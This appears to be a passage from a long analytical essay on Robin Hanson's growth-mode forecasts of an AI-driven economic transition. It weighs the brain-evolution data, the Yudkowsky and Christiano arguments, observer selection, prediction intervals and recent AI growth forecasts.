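Hanson also defended his methods by their record, saying that thousands of researchers had tested the ideas of growth economics over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own ideas about intelligence and few others had used them. In a later post, he wrote that we should test new ideas on familiar subjects, because "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." This is a good reason to trust economists about farming and industry, but a weaker one to trust the brain mode, since economists have hardly tested their ideas about growth on animals such as fish and dinosaurs.

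Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. He took it to predict that growth sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with cells and sex, and later with writing and science. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, thread-like bacteria, single cells with nuclei, sexually reproducing cells, and animals. At most two of these matched the predicted second-largest jumps, and none matched the largest. Among later transitions, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar factors, but Yudkowsky's account seemed to imply a much larger factor for humans. Hanson also found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write.

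Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his scheme, and that the number of animals or people is a poor guide to how fast designs improve. For example, if a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy, and the supply of prey is fixed, the new wolves may replace the old ones while the total number of wolves falls. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky's ideas could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped other data supported them.

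The wolf example protects Yudkowsky's account from Hanson's test but leaves the account with little historical support. The example is also a problem for Hanson. If better hunting can reduce the number of hunters, population growth may not show how fast early humans were improving, and neither the size of the largest brain nor the number of people measures ability directly.

Hanson separates the early transitions from the later ones when he discusses who benefited. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind better hominid brains, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead because their neighbours could copy them. He expects AI to resemble the later cases in this respect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on *Astral Codex Ten*, summarises him as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial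 Revolutions.

Hanson can group the cases differently for different questions without contradicting himself, as the hammer example shows. But listing brains and farming together doesn't show that they are alike in whatever determines the size of a speed-up, so he needs a separate reason to think they are.

Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence did not continue. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, which he described as "one or two bits of surprise". He was therefore treating the pattern as a moderately good guide.

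### What the growth of hominid brains says about better minds

Yudkowsky thought early evolution was relevant to AI, but he used part of the record to make a different argument from Hanson's. Hanson is interested in how slowly animal brains grew compared with later economies, while Yudkowsky asks whether minds became harder to improve as they got better.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly. If size alone separated us from our ape-like ancestors, he argues, the change should have taken much less time than it did. Most of the difference therefore probably lies in how the brain works.

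He then considers the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking would hardly help an animal survive and reproduce, natural selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving the animal more energy for other uses. Because hominid brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue still improved thinking, and that better thinking still led to more surviving children. Economists know of a similar effect in lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

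Yudkowsky admits that the argument gives a direction but no rate. It also relies on the assumption that better brain design drove the growth in size. In Chu's model, tools and fire can make a larger brain's benefits outweigh its drawbacks without any improvement in the brain's design, and the skulls would look the same in either case.

Yudkowsky's second argument is that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But he gives about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. These species are arbitrary markers, and nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, so he relies more on the overall growth of brain size, which looks to him steady or slightly accelerating.

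Steady growth could still hide increasing difficulty if natural selection on brains became stronger over time. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did, but population genetics limits how far this explanation can go. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s. If it does spread, this takes about

2 × ln(N) / s generations,

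where N is the size of the population. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of success and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had become very small, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

This limit applies to the number of offspring, not to the quality of thinking. If people preferred slightly cleverer partners, a tiny improvement in thinking could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts that such sexual selection would weaken his inference.

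Yudkowsky concludes from these arguments that an AI able to improve its own design could advance very quickly. He reasons that natural selection made steady gains by a slow and blind process, so a mind that applied its gains to further improvements should do better. This assumes that improvements that were reasonably easy for natural selection are also reasonably easy for engineers. He gives reasons to expect engineers to do better in general. For example, they can plan a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a few times. But we can't learn from hominid skulls how hard it is to improve a computer program.

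### Whether the human advantage can be repeated

Much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people accumulated over many generations. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the difference in understanding and technology is, in an important sense, a step from zero to one that cannot happen again. If so, the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to what further improvements in minds would bring.

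Yudkowsky considers the objection that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge well. People communicate slowly through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. He also gives the reply that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little could matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The printing press is some evidence against that reply, because it improved an ability people already had and large gains seem to have followed.

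The timing of human growth suggests that accumulated knowledge, rather than brain size, is the main cause of our present lead. The great increases in population and output came after farming began, when brains were no longer growing. Large brains were probably necessary for those increases, but they had existed for a long time without producing them.

### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano accepts that humans surpassed other apes quickly but explains it differently. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes his argument that natural selection on chimpanzees was not mainly favouring technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so a few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things. Once selection began to favour these abilities in our ancestors, progress could be fast because the easy improvements were still available.

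AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities from the start. They should find the easy improvements as they go, which would make progress more gradual. Human evolution would then give little reason to expect AI to leap ahead suddenly.

In the discussion below Ngo's article, the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late. The student learns it quickly, having already learned a lot of mathematics through physics. A graph of the student's knowledge of algebra would show a sudden jump, even though their knowledge of physics had grown steadily throughout.

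Ngo doubts that other animals lack culture simply because natural selection did not favour it. He considers three explanations and gives each a rough probability: that culture is of little use until other skills are well developed (40%), that it would have been useful but individual selection did not favour it (45%), and that the necessary skills are too complex to evolve easily (15%). Only the second strongly supports Christiano's argument.

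For culture to become suddenly useful, small improvements in copying must have large effects. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it lasts about 20. Animals that copied slightly better could keep skills much longer, and later generations could add to them. One commenter objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the total number of skills could still rise gradually.

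Natural selection gives some support to Christiano's explanation. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and a person may gain little by teaching others. But chimpanzees and other animals help each other in some ways, often within families, and Ngo asks why useful teaching could not have begun within families too. A real test would be to breed monkeys for progress towards civilisation and see whether they improved steadily. Shah expects they would, while Ngo slightly doubts it.

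Another argument for a sudden AI leap is that natural selection built human minds, which then improved much faster than selection could improve them, so AI training will produce a similar break. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

Christiano made his point for a different purpose, but it also applies to Hanson's class. Natural selection favours larger brains only when they help animals leave more offspring, and often they do not. The largest brains therefore doubled in size every 34 million years without consistent selection for size. People in farming and industrial economies, by contrast, deliberately try to produce more. This difference may explain some of the speed-up between brains and economies.

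### What any observer would find

Any species that studies its own past will find that its ancestors evolved brains large enough to do this, even if such brains almost never evolve. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) work out how this selection effect influences the evidence.

Take a single step that observers need, with an average waiting time β on a planet that stays habitable for a time L. Among planets where the step happens in time, the probability density of its date t is

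(1/β) × e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−L/β)).

When β is much longer than L, this is close to 1/L for every date. Observers are then about equally likely to find that the step happened early or late, whether its average waiting time is ten or a million times the planet's habitable life. They can therefore learn almost nothing from the date about how lucky they were.

The same applies to several rare steps in a row, which tend to be spread out over the planet's history, whatever their relative difficulty. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that the last part of human evolution was too short to have depended on extreme luck. Suppose there were four rare steps in about 5.3 billion habitable years, counting the billion or so that complex life on Earth may have left. The chance that any given gap between them lasts less than five million years is about 0.4%. For a gap of less than 50 million years, roughly the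 time since our mouse-like ancestors, it is about 4%.

This reasoning assumes that the wait for human intelligence began with our recent ancestors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead treat language and intelligence together as one possible rare step and measure the wait from the origin of sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago. They mention that language may have required an unlikely combination of genetic changes, though other researchers think it evolved gradually under selection. If many kinds of animals could have taken this step and only one did, the fact that hominids took it quickly does not show that it was easy.

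Observer selection affects Hanson's two inputs differently. Observers could exist without blue whales, so the record for body size is largely unaffected. Observer selection does affect the record for relative brain size, because primates hold it for most of the later dates in Russell's first list. Relative brain size accounts for 11 of the brain mode's 16 doublings. Large brains also evolved separately in elephants, toothed whales and some birds. Observers could exist without those animals too, so they are better evidence than our own ancestors that large brains can evolve repeatedly.

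Observer selection also limits which growth rates anyone could have found, because brains had to reach human size while Earth was still habitable. Going from a goldfish's brain to a human one takes about 14 doublings. If animals appeared 550 million years ago and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, brains could have doubled as slowly as once every 110 million years and still reached human size in time. Hanson's doubling time of 34 million years is much shorter, so observer selection alone does not explain it.

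Anyone who looks back on the brain mode must live after the step to something like humans, which explains why that mode had a successor. Hunters and farmers could in principle have wondered whether growth would ever speed up, and for them the answer was open, but nobody could have wondered this during the brain mode. The step to humans is therefore weaker evidence than the later transitions to farming and industry that growth modes generally give way to faster ones.

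## How the early points change the forecast of the next mode

Adding the brain mode barely changes Hanson's forecast of how fast the next growth mode will be, but it moves that mode's predicted arrival roughly 50 to 100 years later. For both forecasts, Hanson assumes that how much growth speeds up at each transition, and how much the economy grows before the next one, are random, with odds that never change, so past transitions are samples of what the next one could be like.

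### Speed

In the CES fit, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next transition speeds up growth by as much as the step from brains to hunting did, the doubling time halves 7.3 times, to 2.1 weeks. A speedup as large as the step to farming (7.9 halvings) gives 1.3 weeks, and one as large as the step to industry (7.2 halvings) gives 2.3 weeks.

The two human steps average 7.55 doublings, which puts the next doubling time at 12 days. Including the brain step lowers the average to 7.47 and raises the forecast doubling time to 13 days. The brain step lies between the other two, so it could not have changed the average much.

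Including the brain step matters more in the plain sum, where Hanson's forecasts of the next doubling time are 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The brain step gives the forecast of 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The two longest forecasts come from the steps into and out of the unnamed extra term. The geometric mean of the forecasts is about seven months for the three steps after brains, and under five months for all four.

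In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson predicted that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The fitted doubling time of 6.3 years gives 9 to 38 days, which is close to his range, so he seems to have used that figure while quoting the observed one. In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests*, he left out brains and described three human ages, with growth becoming at least 50 times faster at each transition.

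Hanson has also used economic theory to estimate growth under machine intelligence, and got a much slower rate. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias quotes his paper as saying that machine intelligence would raise world growth from 4.3% to 45% a year, so that output doubles every 18 months. This doubling time is about 40 times as long as 13 days.

The change would be quick. In one example from Hanson, the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, takes over as gradually as industry did, and first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the 2008 version, output starts doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

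### The certainty that a third speed-up adds

Three forecasts between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks look very precise, and Hanson himself calls the estimate "remarkably precise". A standard prediction interval shows how much of that precision comes from the brain mode. Given n past values, the range for the next one is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where m is the average of the past values and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter. The multiplier t allows for the fact that a few values reveal the true scatter poorly. For a 95% interval, t is 12.7 with two values, 4.3 with three and just under 2 with a great many. The method assumes that the speed-ups, measured in doublings, are independent draws from a single bell-shaped distribution. If so, intervals made this way will contain the next value 95% of the time.

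With the two human speed-ups alone, m is 7.55 and s is 0.49, so the interval runs from −0.15 to 15.25 doublings. Since the industrial mode's doubling time is 6.3 years, the next mode's would be between 85 minutes and 7 years. A 7-year doubling time is slightly slower than the industrial mode's, so the human record doesn't establish that the next mode would be faster.

Adding the brain speed-up gives an m of 7.47 and an s of 0.38. The interval shrinks to between 5.6 and 9.3 doublings, or a doubling time between 3.5 and 48 days. The longest doubling time in the range is now 14 times the shortest, down from about 43,000 times.

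Most of this gain comes from having three values instead of two, because the multiplier falls by a factor of three while the scatter falls by only a quarter. Any speed-up from brains to hunting between about 31 and 1,150 would have narrowed the interval. That range corresponds to brain size doubling once every 7 million to 257 million years. Two unrelated doubling times with a ratio in that range would also have narrowed it, since the formula includes no test of whether a number belongs in the sample.

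The extra certainty therefore depends on accepting the least comparable of the three steps, the only one that switches from brain size to the number of people. Unless there is good reason to treat that step as a draw from the same distribution as the others, the wider interval is better justified.

The speed-ups are not independent either, because the step from brains to hunting and the step from hunting to farming are both calculated from the hunting mode's doubling time. If that time is too short, the first step looks too large and the second too small, which can make the two look more alike than they are. Counting all hominids, as Weiss's total allows, gives a hunting doubling time of 530,000 years. The three speed-ups then become 6.0, 9.2 and 7.2 doublings. Their average still implies a next doubling time of 13 days, but the interval runs from 74 minutes to 9 years, and including the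 brain mode no longer makes the forecast more certain.

The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of brain growth, keeping Hanson's hunting mode at 224,000 years.

| Doubling time of brain size | Speed-up into hunting, in doublings | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mode left out | – | 12 days | 85 minutes to 7 years |
| 46 million years (from Russell's first list) | 7.7 | 12 days | 3.5 to 41 days |
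| 34 million years (Hanson) | 7.3 | 13 days | 3.5 to 48 days |
| 20 million years (slow end of Moravec's range) | 6.5 | 16 days | 33 hours to 6 months |
| 10 million years (fast end of Moravec's range) | 5.5 | 20 days | 6.5 hours to 4 years |
| 1.5 million years (hominid skulls) | 2.7 | 37 days | 3.5 minutes to 1,560 years |

The central forecast stays between 12 and 37 days, but the interval around it varies greatly. Using the growth rate of hominid brains, arguably the most relevant to the start of the hunting mode, makes the interval far wider than including no brain mode.

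### Date

Hanson estimates when the next transition will come by looking at how much each earlier mode grew before another overtook it, and working out when industry will have grown as much. He measures this growth in two ways.

One way to measure a mode's growth is to compare world product at the end of its period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. In the plain sum, this gives 3.2 doublings for the unnamed extra term, 7.5 for farming and 8.7 for hunting. Industry would match the extra term in 1963, farming in 2032, hunting in 2066 and the brain mode's 16 doublings in 2162. His rounded figures do not reproduce these dates exactly. The dates for farming and hunting are 34 years apart, long enough for more than two doublings at industry's rate, although the two modes differ by only 1.2 doublings.

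In the CES fit, the same method gives two dates that had already passed when Hanson wrote. Industry matched farming's number of doublings in 1976 and hunting's in 1996. It had added more than nine doublings by 2000 because, in a gradual transition, the new mode raises output long before it dominates. Only the brain mode's 16 doublings give a date that was then still in the future, 2072.

His other method counts how many times a mode's own term doubles while it is the largest term. In the CES fit, industry's term becomes the largest only in 2020, so its count starts then. At 6.3 years per doubling, industry matches farming's count in 2067, hunting's in 2075 and the brain mode's in 2120.

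| Fit and method | Dates from later modes | Date from the brain mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, growth added to world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth added to world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the largest term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| 2008 article, rounded doublings | already overdue | about 2075 |

In round numbers, Hanson's 2008 article counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. Based on the human eras alone, he wrote, "we seem already overdue for another transition." Including the 16 doublings of brain size allowed him to expect one around 2075 instead. For industry to reach 16 doublings by then, the remaining six would have to take about 11 years each, less than the 15 years he gives for the current economy. At 15 years each, they would last until about 2098.

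The choice of method affects the forecast even more than the brain mode does. Within the CES fit, changing the counting method moves the human dates by 79 to 91 years and the brain date by 48. A mode's starting point also matters. When Hanson fitted only the data up to 1900, industry's midpoint shifted by 40 years, which would delay the dates from the second method by about as much. Hanson concludes that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

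Adding the brain mode makes the next mode's speed look more certain, because the three speed-ups are similar, but makes its date look less certain, because the three counts of doublings differ. Under the second method, with 7.6 doublings for farming and 8.9 for hunting, the latest date in the prediction interval is 2162. Adding 16 doublings for brains moves it to 2230. The early ends of these intervals fall below zero doublings, which is impossible, so a bell curve suits these counts poorly.

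The second method's count of doublings is also sensitive to the rate of brain growth. If the largest brain doubled every 46 million years, it doubled 12 times in 550 million years, and the method gives a date of 2095. If it doubled every 20 million years, there were 27.5 doublings and the date is 2193. Assuming faster brain growth therefore makes the predicted next mode slower and later.

Hanson's forecasts from other methods differ just as widely. In June 1998, Hanson said the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published that same month, used a model of investment. In the model's slow mode, people's preference for spending now rather than later limits rates of return, and in its fast mode, the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years.

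The most common version of Hanson's forecast, "within a century or so", covers most of these dates. The reader on Overcoming Bias who quoted his growth model complained that a jump in 2130 would make Hanson "right" after most of his audience had died.

Curves that accelerate continuously give earlier dates without using data on brains. In Roodman's model, the median year in which world product becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that growth never explodes is about one in 10^69. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, plus or minus ten years. Roodman knows that infinite output is physically impossible, and suggests that his result is a sign that output could still rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

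### Whether industry is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years

Hanson's forecasts of a doubling time measured in weeks start from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year. World product grew by only about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

In his 2004 essay, Hanson attributed the gap to an unfinished industrial transition. In the CES formula, the weight on industry reaches 90% only around 2235, when output would be doubling about every seven years. On the same curve, the world economy should be growing by almost 6% a year in 2026. If the next mode arrives in 2067, it would begin while the economy was still doubling about every ten years.

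The curve also implies that growth accelerated between 1950 and 2003, with the doubling time falling from 19 years to under 14. But Hanson wrote in 2008 that, according to data from the economic historian Angus Maddison, world growth had been "relatively steady" over that period, and that the data gave little support to the idea that growth had recently been accelerating.

Roodman says the conventional view is that economic growth will converge to 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. The economy would then take at least 28 years to double and would never reach the fitted doubling time.

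Using the observed 15 years for industry's doubling time, instead of the extrapolated 6.3, changes both the forecast's starting point and the step from farming to industry. That step shrinks from 7.2 doublings to 5.8, so the speed-ups agree less closely. Using the plain sum without its extra term, all three speed-ups together give a central forecast of six weeks and an interval from 21 hours to 5.4 years. The two human speed-ups alone give an interval from a sixth of a second to 2.8 million years, which is too wide to be useful. The brain mode makes even more difference with the 15-year figure, but the much narrower range of 3.5 to 48 days requires both the brain mode and the extrapolated 6.3 years.

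### Deep history in recent forecasts of AI

In an Info-Tech interview from about 2026, *Our Guest Robin Hanson Discusses*, Hanson said he had come to fear, and maybe expect, a longer wait for the future described in his book *The Age of Em*. In that future, computer copies of human brains do most of the work. He still sees a substantial chance that such copies will be the first human-level AI.

He also uses the sequence of eras to predict that AIs will come to run the world. Foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, so he expects the newest form to dominate again. This argument doesn't need a growth rate for brains. The historian Ian Morris makes a similar comparison in an interview about *whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*. He says that bigger-brained human species repeatedly replaced others, and that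 the losers could not have stopped it. Morris expects machine intelligence to increase growth greatly, but he doesn't derive a doubling time from the fossil record.

Other forecasts based only on the human eras predict slower growth. In 2025, Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* put annual world growth below 0.01% in the stone age, below 1% under farming and between 1% and 10% under industry. It concluded that a fourth age would bring double-digit growth, with output doubling in years, and that AI was the best candidate to cause it. Hanson forecasts a doubling time of weeks from the same three eras because he uses fitted rates instead of broad ranges. His hunting mode grew by only 0.0003% a year, so a range that runs up to 0.01% obscures most of the increase in growth rate from hunting to farming.

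Many arguments about AI and growth use an even shorter history. An Economist feature quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* begins with growth of 0.1% a year over the 17 centuries before 1700. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that growth above 30% a year is plausible this century, partly because growth rates rose over 10,000 years. But it finds no sign of acceleration in the richest countries since 1900.

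Hanson is now also cited in support of very long timelines. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said that he likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated. Because that share is still very small, the trend puts full automation centuries away. They disagreed, and preferred to count the major abilities that AI still needs before it could speed up growth, perhaps tenfold. If growth were ten times today's rate, the economy would double roughly every two years.

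Even the boldest forecasts by people working on AI are for much slower growth than in Hanson's next mode. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of these forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for the economy to double every year in the 2030s.

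Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but expect long delays before it affects the economy. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic in which growth ranges from 2.4% to 15.4% a year. Most of these figures are for advanced economies, which usually grow more slowly than the world as a whole.

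| Forecast or record | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "modest" scenario | 2.4% | 29 years |
| World product, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Baseline in Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Anthropic's "substantial" scenario | 5.4% | 13 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Hanson's fitted industrial mode | 11.6% | 6.3 years |
| Anthropic's "extreme" scenario | 15.4% | 4.8 years |
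| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Douglas | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's next mode | about 67-million-fold | about 2 weeks |

Growth in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario is only a little faster than the rate Hanson's CES fit gives for ordinary industry. If growth rose to between 10% and 15%, we could not tell from the growth figures alone whether a new mode had begun or the industrial one had reached its full speed.

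*A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives a reason to expect a slow transition even if machines can eventually do every human task. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but workers are not 100 million times as productive, because tasks that have not improved limit total output. In Hanson's formula, these "weak links" would mean a low value of *a* and a gradual takeover. But his example for the 2040s already uses industry's very low value, and the takeover still lasts only a few years because the new mode doubles so quickly. So the two accounts differ mainly over how fast the new mode can grow.

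Technologists and economists have remained far apart on this question even when offered incentives to find common ground, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The article suggests that their starting beliefs may matter more than their beliefs about AI. A two-week doubling time will seem absurd to a forecaster who starts from 150 years of steady American growth at about 2%, but typical to one who starts from Hanson's sequence. The next decade may not settle the disagreement, because Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and most of the dates Hanson derives from the brain mode fall around then or later.
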